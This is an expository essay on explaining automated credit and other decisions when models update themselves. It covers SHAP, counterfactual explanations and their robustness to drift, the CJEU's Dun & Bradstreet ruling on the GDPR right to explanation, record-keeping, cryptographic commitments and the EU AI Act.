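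The case for using these methods in debugging is much stronger, and Bordt and colleagues accept it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new examples from the same collection. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the messages' technical headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would have been of little use on messages from elsewhere. An engineer doesn't need a unique true reason to debug a model, because one suspicious word is enough to start an investigation. The engineer can remove the word, retrain the model and see what happens, and loses only an afternoon if the explanation was misleading.

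### After an update

An update can also make an explanation misleading. When the default described earlier changed the lender's weights to 0.954 and −1.509, the refused applicant's contributions, compared with the average borrower, moved from −1.0 and −1.5 to −0.954 and −1.509. That difference hardly matters, but the average borrower can change too. If the lender opens a branch in a poorer town and the average borrower's income falls from 4 to 3.4, the contribution of income shrinks from −1.0 to −0.4 even if the weights stay the same.

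An explanation of a past refusal remains true after the tool updates itself. If the lender saved the weights and the comparison case, anyone can reproduce each factor's contribution years later. But the explanation no longer accurately describes the current tool, which is the one that matters to a customer who wants to apply again or a doctor who is learning when to trust a diagnosis.

Haug, Zürn and colleagues developed CDLEEDS, a system that detects stale explanations without recomputing them all. It relies on local accuracy, which requires the contributions to add up to the gap between the model's outputs for the case and for the comparison case. If that gap has changed, at least one contribution must have changed. The software can calculate the gap from the two outputs without computing any contributions. To save more work and reduce the effect of chance, it groups similar recent cases,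 compares the average gap in the older and newer halves of each group, and raises an alert if the difference is statistically significant. The comparison case is a moving average in which old data gradually lose influence.

The researchers tested this with a logistic regression on four data streams. They followed 100 cases in each stream and recomputed a case's SHAP values only after an alert or when the case moved to a different group.

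| Data stream | Recalculations avoided | Average error in the contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (personal data) | 80% | 0.10 |
| Bank marketing | 96% | 0.16 |
| TüEyeQ (an IQ test) | 96% | 0.45 |
| Electricity | 56% | 0.11 |

Haug, Zürn and colleagues call the errors negligible because some contributions were as large as 17.5 or −24. That comparison is generous, since an error of 0.45 could easily change the order of two small contributions. They chose logistic regression partly because its SHAP values take little computation, so the test does not show how well the method works for the complex models that would benefit most from it.

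The method can also miss a change in the main reason for a refusal. Suppose an update changes the lender's weight on income from 1 to 1.5 and its weight on debt from −1.5 to −1. Compared with the average borrower, the refused applicant's income contribution changes from −1.0 to −1.5 and the debt contribution from −1.5 to −1.0. The main reason is now income instead of debt, but the total is still −2.5, so a check of the total doesn't detect the change. Other applicants' totals would change, and the system might raise an alert for their groups, but not necessarily for this applicant's group.

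A better solution would be to update each contribution along with the model. For a linear model with a fixed comparison case, this takes one multiplication, because the change in a contribution is the change in the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison value. For the applicant's income, that is −0.046 × −1 = +0.046. Haug, Zürn and colleagues would like all attribution methods to allow such incremental updates, but observe that most still depend on computationally intensive sampling. A developer who releases a new neural network every few hours would therefore have to decide which explanations are worth updating.

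### Models that need no separate explanation

The weaknesses of post-hoc explanation led the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin to argue in a 2019 article that, for important decisions, designers should stop trying to explain black boxes and build models that are interpretable from the start. Babic and Cohen take a similar view in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). They define interpretable models as simple and usually additive ones, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees, and call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because they may not reflect what actually led to the decision. With an interpretable model, the rule that made the decision is also the explanation. The lender would not need SHAP to find that each £10,000 of income adds one point, but it would still need a comparison case to name a main reason.

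The dispute is about how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models. Babic and Cohen believe that these models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that lawmakers should face this trade-off openly instead of hoping that explanations will let them avoid it. Rudin seems more optimistic, judging by the title of an article in which she and Joanna Radin ask why people use black boxes when they don't need to. Krishna and colleagues were not studying this question, but they report the accuracy of the models they trained on the two tables of personal data.

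| Model | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The simplest model is as good as the neural network on COMPAS and within a point of the best model on German Credit. The German Credit test used only 200 applicants, so chance could shift each figure by about 6 points, and a specialist might have got better results from the complex models. Still, these results give a lender with a few dozen facts about each applicant little reason to assume that a black box will be more accurate, though they don't apply to scans or free text.

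It is less clear how much an interpretable model helps if it changes every day. Each day's version is as easy to read as the last, and Hatherley's doctor, who gets two different diagnoses for matching patients, could see which weight had caused the difference. But people may not know the current rule, even if it is easy to read. A loan adviser who has memorised the weights must look them up again after each update to tell customers how the model would assess them. A decision tree can be even harder to keep up with, because new data may replace its first question and rearrange everything below it.

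The lender could collect data continuously but release new weights once a month, with a notice of what has changed. Customers and staff would then have time to learn the rule, but the model would be up to a month out of date. That delay may matter little for a risk that changes slowly, as the risk of default often does.

Monthly releases would not help with correlated inputs. If the lender retrained the model from scratch each month on slightly different data, the larger weight could shift back and forth between declared salary and bank deposits while the decisions stayed almost the same. Someone who read two versions in full could still wrongly conclude that the lender had changed its mind about what makes a good borrower.

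## A refused loan explained by what would have changed the outcome

A refused applicant may care more about what it would take to get the loan than about how much income and debt each contributed to the refusal. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one on request for any automated decision. In their example, a bank tells a customer who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The lender's refused applicant, who owes £20,000 and also earns £30,000, would have needed an income of £40,000, because 4 − 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.

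### Finding the nearest approved case

Training keeps the cases fixed and changes the weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and changes the case. Starting from the real case x, the software looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the original and altered cases. λ sets how heavily missing the desired output is penalized. The software raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

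Suppose only the applicant's income may change, and each extra £10,000 adds 1 to the distance. The desired score is 0, so the expression becomes λ(x′ − 4)² + (x′ − 3), which is smallest at x′ = 4 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 1, the answer is £35,000, which isn't enough for the loan. It rises to £39,500 with λ = 10 and £39,950 with λ = 100, approaching £40,000 as λ grows.

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the desired result for it, and close if it differs little from the real case. It should also be plausible, meaning it resembles cases that occur in practice. Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test. With a crude measure of distance, the search proposed a grade average of −1.6 for one student and a race of 0.3 for another, although the data recorded race only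 as 0 or 1. With a better measure and race restricted to those two values, the results made sense. For example, one student would have had an average predicted grade if their test score had been 34.0.

For the black students, the search also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

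Wachter and colleagues argue that a statement of what would have changed the outcome helps people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, without having to follow the model's calculations. If the letter says that an income of £40,000 would have been enough and the applicant already earns £41,000, the lender must have the wrong figure. Some methods of finding these counterfactuals need only the model's outputs. Growing Spheres, for instance, tries random cases at increasing distances from the real one until the model accepts one. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP's contributions can't predict what a change would do. A counterfactual avoids this weakness because the software has already run the model on the changed case.

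### Who chooses the advice?

The applicant could also have got the loan by owing about £13,300 on the same income, or by earning £35,000 and owing about £16,700. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by that factor's median absolute deviation, which is how far people typically are from the median. If that is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, the rise in income has a distance of 1 and the cut in debt a distance of 1.33, so the letter recommends earning more. If debts vary as widely as incomes, the cut in debt has a distance of 0.67, and the letter recommends owing less.

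Neither calculation considers which change is easier for this applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticise the method for this and for treating a change in a number as if it were an action. Someone who changes jobs to earn more also loses their length of service. If the model counts length of service but the letter doesn't mention it, the applicant may follow the advice and still be refused. The lender's interests can also influence which changes the letter suggests. A letter that explains how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate may not help a borrower who could have qualified for a low one.

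Wachter and colleagues recommend giving applicants several different counterfactuals so they can choose for themselves. But a lender that wants to keep its rule secret can't give many. Two are enough to expose the simple model here, because a line drawn through the point for £40,000 of income and £20,000 of debt and the point for £30,000 of income and £13,300 of debt separates every approval from every refusal. Barocas and colleagues expect that giving enough counterfactuals would reveal other models too.

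They also compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American credit law requires lenders to give. The official guidance suggests finding the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Like SHAP, this compares the applicant with a reference group. It can reveal that something the applicant cannot change counted heavily against them. A counterfactual that looks for the easiest change would leave this out, so counterfactuals are better as advice than as justification.

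### The same advice after an update

Suppose the applicant takes a year to reach £40,000. In the meantime, another borrower defaults and the lender's software adjusts the weights as described earlier. The letter was true when the lender sent it, but the required income is now about £42,200, so the applicant scores about −0.21 and is refused again. Cutting the debt to £13,300 instead would not have helped, because that now gives a score of about −0.16.

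*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) uses the phrase in its title for cases like this, in which people successfully follow the advice but are still refused because the model has been retrained. The method makes such cases likely because it looks for the smallest change that would win approval. That change takes the applicant only to the edge of the approved region, where even a tiny unfavourable update invalidates the advice.

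Advice can also fail when the model stays the same, because the applicant may change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that an applicant who follows the advice will assume it still holds when she is two years older, but with a complex model it may not. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) treats the new application as a second decision about the same person, whose unrecorded circumstances may have changed. A lender that wants its advice to last therefore has to allow for changes in both the applicant and the model.

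### How quickly advice goes out of date

Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, tested counterfactuals on models that keep learning. They used three artificial data streams in which the correct rule changes gradually. In one, called Rotating Hyperplane, the boundary between the two classes rotates. The two models were an online logistic regression and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows and changes with the stream. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 cases, generated counterfactuals, and then let the model learn from another 2,000 cases as they arrived. They repeated each test five times.

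The initial counterfactuals came from RobX, a method designed to produce explanations that survive changes to the model. The table shows the share still valid at the end, with and without repairs along the way.

| Stream | Model | Left alone | Repaired, plausibility only | Repaired, validity and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane | Logistic regression | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
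| Rotating Hyperplane | Hoeffding tree | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Sine | Logistic regression | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sine | Hoeffding tree | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| SEA | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SEA | Hoeffding tree | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the first stream, about two thirds or more of the untouched explanations failed, while on the third almost none did. So how long advice lasts depends heavily on how the world changes, which a lender can't know when it writes the letter. The figure of 0.35 is very uncertain, since its standard deviation over the five repeats was 0.34. All the figures leave out people whom the updated model would accept as they are, because they no longer need advice.

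### Repairing an explanation

After every ten new cases, the repair software checks each stored counterfactual. If the current model already accepts the original case, the software retires the explanation. If the model now rejects the counterfactual, or gives the desired result a probability below 0.6, the software moves it a short distance:

x′ ← x′ + 0.05 × d

The direction d combines a correction, weighted 2, with a pull back towards the original case, weighted 1. The software scales d to length 1, so every step is the same size. The pull keeps the advice from becoming more demanding than necessary. When Kostrzewa and colleagues gave both parts equal weight, average validity fell from over 0.99 for both types of repair to 0.85 for one and 0.79 for the other.

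The two types correct the counterfactual differently. The plausibility-only type moves it towards nearby recent cases that had the desired outcome and that the model classifies correctly. The other type tries small random changes to the counterfactual, fits a straight-line approximation to the model's outputs, much as LIME does, and moves the counterfactual in the direction that raises the probability of the desired result. Occasionally it also moves the counterfactual towards recent cases, even if it is still valid. Kostrzewa and colleagues think the second type did slightly worse on decision trees because a tree's output changes in jumps, which a straight-line approximation may fit poorly.

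After the update, the lender's model gives an income of £40,000 a repayment probability of about 45%. The applicant would need about £46,500 to reach 60%. This higher target provides some protection against the next update, but it is £4,300 more than the current model requires.

A fresh search with Growing Spheres also gave perfect validity on every stream, and its counterfactuals were much closer to the original cases. On Rotating Hyperplane with logistic regression, the average distance was 0.28, compared with 0.57 for both types of repair. However, the repaired counterfactuals were more plausible. In the same test, about half of the recent cases nearest to a fresh counterfactual had the desired outcome, compared with at least 92% of those nearest to a repaired one. Repair was also faster than running RobX again. With the Hoeffding tree on that stream, 200 rounds of repair took less than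 3 seconds, while a single new run of RobX took over 8.

Kostrzewa and colleagues call the work an initial proof of concept. They used only artificial data with few inputs and gradual changes, so it is unclear how the method would perform on real loan applications or after a sudden recession. A repaired explanation also doesn't help an applicant who never hears about it. Even with a valid explanation again, someone who has spent a year reaching £40,000 still has no loan and now has a new target to meet.

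### Advice built to last

A lender could instead build a margin into the original advice. If the letter had given £45,000 as the required income, the applicant would still have got the loan after one or two defaults like the one above, but not after three. But if no default occurs, the applicant has worked for an extra £5,000 of income that the loan didn't require.

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) offers a way to choose the margin. Its method, BetaRCE, starts with a counterfactual from any other method. The user specifies which changes to the model the advice should survive, such as retraining with a different random starting point or a slightly different sample of the data. BetaRCE trains a set of models with such changes, 32 in the main experiments, and counts how many give the desired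 result. It uses this count to calculate a cautious lower limit for the probability that another such model would also give that result. If the limit is below the level the user wants, BetaRCE searches outwards for the nearest case that meets that level.

For a level of 90% with 95% confidence, all 32 models must agree. By my calculation, the lower limit is then about 94%, but it falls to about 88% if one model disagrees. The lender can train the 32 models once and use them to check every applicant's advice.

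Stępka and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, including HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit. Each figure below is the share of HELOC counterfactuals that a retrained neural network still accepted.

| Method | New random start | Resampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 75% | 79% |
| BetaRCE, aiming for 90% | 90% | 88% |
| RobX, the more cautious setting | 96% | 96% |

In the first row, a quarter of the ordinary counterfactuals failed when only the network's random starting point changed. BetaRCE came close to its target in both tests, but for resampled data its advice was about 60% further from the applicant's real situation than Growing Spheres' advice. RobX did better here, and its advice was closer to the applicant's situation than BetaRCE's was for resampled data, but it doesn't let the lender request a particular probability and its settings need tuning for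 each dataset.

BetaRCE's guarantee covers only the kinds of change that the user specified. In tests with other kinds, the advice often still survived, with the share falling by up to 4 percentage points, but the guarantee no longer applied. This is a serious limit for a self-updating tool because the lender can resample its past borrowers but can't sample next year's. RobX's results also show that surviving one retraining is weak evidence of surviving many. Its advice survived 96% of the retrainings on HELOC, yet in tests by Kostrzewa and colleagues, its explanations had a validity of only 0.29 on one drifting stream. The datasets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) also found that robust advice can lose validity as conditions follow a trend.

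Because the model may change, all these methods make the applicant do more than the current version requires. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes that the lender share this burden by using model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can be about equally accurate. When the lender retrains, for example, it could produce several candidates and release one that still accepts most people who follow its earlier advice. This resembles the compatibility score for medical tools, except that it protects promises about future cases rather than past correct answers.

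### Explaining why the rule moved

An applicant who is refused a second time may also ask why the requirement went up. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, offer part of an answer by explaining the change in the data. They train a new model to predict whether a case dates from before or after the change. If the model does no better than chance for a certain kind of case, that kind has become neither more nor less common. If it does better, they apply an ordinary explanation method to the model to find out which details of a case indicate its date.

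Suppose 10% of the lender's applicants earned less than £20,000 before it opened a branch in a poorer town, and 40% do now. If the lender takes equal numbers of cases from both periods, a case with such an income is 80% likely to be recent, and an explanation of the new model would point to low incomes. If the data included repayment outcomes, the method could also show that borrowers with a given income and debt now default more often. This version needs a known date for the change, which is hard to detect, but a related version by Hinder and colleagues works without one.

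An account of the data still doesn't show what the lender's model learned from them. In this example, a single default raised the required income, and that default could happen by chance in a population that hasn't changed. A search for drift would then correctly find none, even though the applicant had lost the loan.

### Should the lender honour old advice?

Wachter and colleagues anticipated the problem. They note that advice remains useful if the model changes little, or if the lender "artificially" freezes it for the individual and uses the old version to judge a later application. The lender could also agree by contract to grant the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a set period. Barocas and colleagues credit them with the stronger view that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, but in the 2017 article they only mention the contract as an option for the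 lender.

To freeze the model, the lender must keep a copy of the version in force on the day of the refusal. It can then assess an applicant who has partly followed the advice. For example, the old rule would accept someone who earns £39,000 and owes £19,000, with a score of 0.05. A contract needs only a short record, such as "income of at least £40,000 and debt of at most £20,000 by 1 October", but this applicant would not meet its terms. The contract would also have to specify what else must stay the same, such as the applicant's job.

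The cost to the lender of honouring its earlier advice depends on how much the model has changed. The model's cut-off at an even chance of repayment makes sense if a repaid loan earns as much as a defaulted one loses, say £1,000 in each case. The updated model gives the applicant with £40,000 a repayment probability of about 44.7%, so honouring the advice costs the lender about £106 on average. After three defaults of the same kind, the probability would be about 34.9% and the average cost about £302. The lender bears this cost only for people the current model would refuse, since everyone else gets the loan anyway, so it can't assume that gains in other cases will offset the losses.

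These costs arise only if the new version is right. If a chance default changed the weights, the old estimate may be as good as the new one, and honouring the advice may cost nothing. If interest rates have risen and people in the applicant's position now default more often, the lender will lose money. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) warns that advice on how to get a loan can also harm an applicant who is likely to default. A promise to honour the advice also gives applicants a reason to meet the stated figure without improving their finances, for instance by repaying the bank with an unrecorded loan from a relative.

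If a lender honours its promise, two people with identical finances may get different decisions on the same day because one of them has an old letter. That seems fair to me if that person changed jobs or gave up savings because of the letter, and the lender encouraged this. Mortgage lenders already hold an offered interest rate for a limited time, although rates change daily. A lender could likewise honour the letter for long enough that an applicant could realistically follow its advice, except where the loan has become clearly unaffordable. Six months might be enough to pay off a small debt, but a large rise in income may take longer than any lender would wait.

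If the lender doesn't want to make a promise, it should at least date the explanation, say that the rule may change, and offer to check the figures again before the applicant does anything expensive. Telling the applicant "You need an income of £40,000" is a prediction about a model that the lender may not have trained yet, whereas "An income of £40,000 would have been enough on 3 March" accurately describes a past decision.

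An organisation can promise a result only if it controls that result. Wachter and colleagues also generated counterfactuals for a diabetes model. One gave the insulin level at which a woman's risk score would have been 0.51. A hospital could keep using the old model for her, but this would preserve only her score. If the new version is more accurate, she is better off knowing its estimate, even if she has reached the insulin level given in the counterfactual.

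## The Dun and Bradstreet judgment and the duty to explain a decision

A lender may choose whether to honour its old advice, but in the European Union it sometimes has to explain an old decision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone affected by an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what a firm must supply.

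### A refusal over €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by an agency that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret. It had already told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced. The agency told her nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough.

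CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the score the agency had given her indicated very good credit, even though the operator had refused her for bad credit. In its request for guidance from the Court of Justice, the court considered it highly likely that the agency's information was untrue (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

An Austrian enforcement order must specify exactly what a party has to do, so the Vienna court asked a professor to work out what the agency had to disclose. He wanted it to disclose the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which that value would stay the same. CK could then recalculate her score.

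A firm could still invent a formula that gave the right score for one person. The professor therefore also asked for at least 100 other people's scores, calculated with the same rule within six months of CK's. Alternatively, the court could pick at least 25 of them for full documentation. The agency would have to justify any score that the formula did not reproduce, and if doubts remained, an expert would inspect its systems. If a false formula gave the wrong score for 5% of people, checking 100 randomly chosen cases would have a more than 99% chance of exposing it, and checking 25 would have about a 72% chance.

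### What the Court held

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to contest certain automated decisions and give their point of view, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons.

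The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a firm does not meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. But the complexity of its tool does not excuse it from giving an explanation. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This comes close to a counterfactual explanation, although the judges did not use the term or say that such a statement would always be enough.

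The agency also had to explain why the result of the actual profiling differed from the one it had given CK. If it had withheld the profile that the operator used, she was entitled to see that profile.

A firm that invokes trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The Court did not adopt the professor's list and left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive.

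### Later cases in Austria and Germany

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description would probably not be enough and that the answer had to fit the individual case.

In May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint from 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. During the proceedings, it emerged that the agency had sent scores to other companies in 2016 and 2018. It had also ignored repeated requests to show the court the alleged secrets, so the court rejected its claim of secrecy and gave it four weeks to explain its scoring. The article doesn't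 name the agency, but it may well be the one in CK's case, since both merged with another company on the same day in 2021.

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) also gave the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier four weeks to provide an explanation, in a case the campaign group noyb brought for a consumer. In Germany, the regional court in Bayreuth ordered an agency to explain particular scores and awarded the claimant €3,000. The order, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), identified scores by date and by the version of the scoring method, such as "Version 3.0". Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

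In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. This is why CK could demand an explanation from the agency and not only from the phone operator. Other courts have limited who can use the right. OLG Nürnberg (2025), a higher regional court in Germany, took the view that a score isn't an automated decision if it is only one criterion among others, and that it isn't enough that the score might have influenced the outcome.

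Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has ruled similarly since December 2025. On 11 June, it decided a case in which a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The lower court had found that a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments, but not that this had happened to him. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the right to an explanation requires a concrete decision. The company that bought the score will often hold the evidence of such a decision, so an applicant may lose the right because that company kept poor records. The Bayreuth court eased this problem for applicants by presuming, unless proven otherwise, that a company that pays for scores relies on them.

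On the same day, the Austrian court ruled in another case that the general economic statistics in a scoring formula are not in themselves personal data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that the judges left open whether an agency must disclose these statistics when it explains a decision. Kellner and Legath's *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (2025) reports another request to the Court of Justice about automated scoring, so the limits may change again.

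### If the tool has changed since

The Court did not consider what happens if a scoring tool changes between the decision and the request for an explanation. But its words "actually applied" suggest that the firm must explain the version that made the decision, since the current version was never applied to the person. This inference fits the Court's insistence that the agency explain the "actual" profiling and not some other calculation.

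The difference matters even for the lender's small model. Before the update, the refused applicant would have needed an income of £40,000. If the lender answers a later request by running the current model, it will tell her that she needed about £42,200, which was not true on the day it refused her. A series of repaid loans could instead loosen the rule so much that the current model would approve her. A clerk who looked up her score would then tell her that she had good credit, as the agency told CK. Nothing in the judgment suggests that an update caused the contradiction in CK's case, but a self-updating tool could produce one without anybody lying.

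The professor's test also assumes a stable rule. If the lender's software changes the weights after every loan, the version that refused CK's counterpart may have scored only that application, and the other 99 scores the test needs would not exist. The lender could instead run a saved copy of that version on 100 stored applications. An inspector could then check whether the explanation describes the saved copy correctly, but would need other evidence that this copy made the decision.

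Such requests can concern decisions made years earlier. The complaint that the Federal Administrative Court decided in May 2025 was more than six years old, and one of the scores was about nine years old. A developer who keeps only last month's version could not explain either score.

But the GDPR also discourages firms from storing personal data indefinitely. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, state that a firm should not keep personal data solely to answer possible future requests. The Court of Justice considered a similar conflict under an earlier law in 2009, after the city of Rotterdam had deleted records of who had received a resident's data. It held that the right of access must extend to the past, and that governments should set storage periods that balance this right against the burden of keeping the records. By analogy, a lender could keep the data it needs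 for as long as an applicant can still bring a claim, and then delete it. Storing the model is less of a problem than storing the applications, because three weights don't usually identify anybody.

### What a firm needs to keep

To reconstruct a decision later, a firm needs more than a copy of the model:

- the exact version, including any code or stored notes that affect the output
- the input as the model received it, including data from other companies
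- the surrounding software, such as the program that prepares the input and the cut-off for approval
- the random settings, if the tool makes any random choices
- the original output and the time of the decision

It is easy to overlook that the input can change too. If an applicant's debt comes from a credit agency's database, the figure there may be different a month later. Running the right version of the tool on the new figure would then not explain the original decision.

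The lender's whole record fits on a few lines. Saving every version of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, for a year would take about 1,750 terabytes, assuming a terabyte for each version and a new version every five hours. If Cursor saved only the differences between versions, and these were as small as the ones it sends between its computers, the total would be nearer 90 terabytes. A company that trains such models could probably afford that much storage.

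Even a complete record may not reproduce the output exactly because, as with Composer, rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on how many other requests it is handling at the time. An error this small matters to a loan applicant only if the score is almost exactly at the cut-off. In a language model, it can change one word, and every later word builds on the changed text. If a tool calls another company's model, that company may also have withdrawn the model.

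A firm should therefore save the original output and use the reconstruction as a check. If the saved score is −1 and the replay gives −0.9999999, the record is sound. It is also sensible to calculate the explanation on the day of the decision, while the version used for it is still running, and store it with the rest of the record. The firm can then send this explanation years later, and needs the old version only if somebody disputes the explanation.

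### Proving which version decided

An applicant or a judge might still suspect the lender of saving a respectable-looking model after the event. Cryptography offers a remedy that does not require the lender to publish its model. Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose that organisations commit themselves to a decision rule before they use it. One simple way to make such a commitment is

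c = H(r, v)

Here v is the file containing the version, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The process has four steps:

1. Before a version goes into use, the lender calculates c and gives it to the regulator or publishes it.
2. The lender keeps v and r secret.
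3. If somebody disputes a decision, the lender shows v and r to the court.
4. The court's expert calculates H(r, v) and checks that it matches c.

The lender can't substitute another model, because with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. The random number keeps the model secret, because without it a competitor could find the lender's three weights by hashing every plausible combination. If each weight lies between −5 and 5 and has three decimal places, there are about a trillion combinations, and a computer that tests a billion per second would finish in about 17 minutes.

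To show which version handled a particular application, the lender must also commit to a record of each decision's version, input and output. With such a record, CK could have learned which of the two contradictory results the agency had sent to the phone operator. Kroll and colleagues add zero-knowledge proofs, which let a firm prove that a committed rule produces a certain output from a committed input without revealing the rule. For large neural networks, these proofs take far more computation than the decision itself. The proofs would be most useful where the trade secret is valuable or checking the rule would expose other people's data.

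A commitment shows that the lender applied the rule it had fixed in advance, rather than one made up for an unwelcome applicant. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. It does not show whether the rule is good. A lender could commit to the rule that penalises drivers of red sports cars, apply it consistently, and pass every check.

For a self-updating tool, even the consistency is limited. Two identical applicants may get different decisions an hour apart, and the commitments would prove only that each decision came from the version then in force. The lender could also commit to its update procedure and its loan records, so that an expert could check each update. In the small model, the expert would confirm that one default changed the weight on income from 1 to 0.954. The applicant would know that nobody had tampered with the weights, but might still reasonably object to losing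 a loan because of a stranger's default.

### The AI Act and American refusal notices

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most tools for judging people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically while they operate. Firms must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which is far too short for disputes like the Austrian ones. Article 12 also doesn't explicitly require a saved copy of every version, so a developer could have a log showing that version 812 refused an applicant but have already deleted that version.

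Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The lender's tool has such a loop because it learns only from people who got a loan. If a few chance defaults make it refuse nearly everyone with a certain income, it will receive almost no further evidence about them and may never correct the mistake. The lender could approve a small random sample of these applicants to see whether they repay, which would help correct the rule but would not explain any single refusal.

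Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system, even when a person made the final decision based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It could therefore help some applicants whom the courts in Nuremberg and Vienna would turn away.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 12 and 15, but it depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so applicants may find it hard to use before the other duties take effect.

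Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to explain why they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
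|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Whoever is responsible for the automated decision | The organisation using the system | The lender |
| When | On request | On request | Normally within 30 days of a complete application, or later on request |
| What | Procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Specific principal reasons |
| If a person made the final decision | Only if that person relied heavily on the automated result | Covered | Covered |

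The American deadline suits a self-updating tool because a lender that works out its reasons when it refuses an application doesn't need to reconstruct an old version of the tool. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep for 25 months the information they used to assess a consumer's application. But a list of principal reasons is less informative than the explanation the Court of Justice described, and the reasons listed depend on which comparison group the lender chooses.

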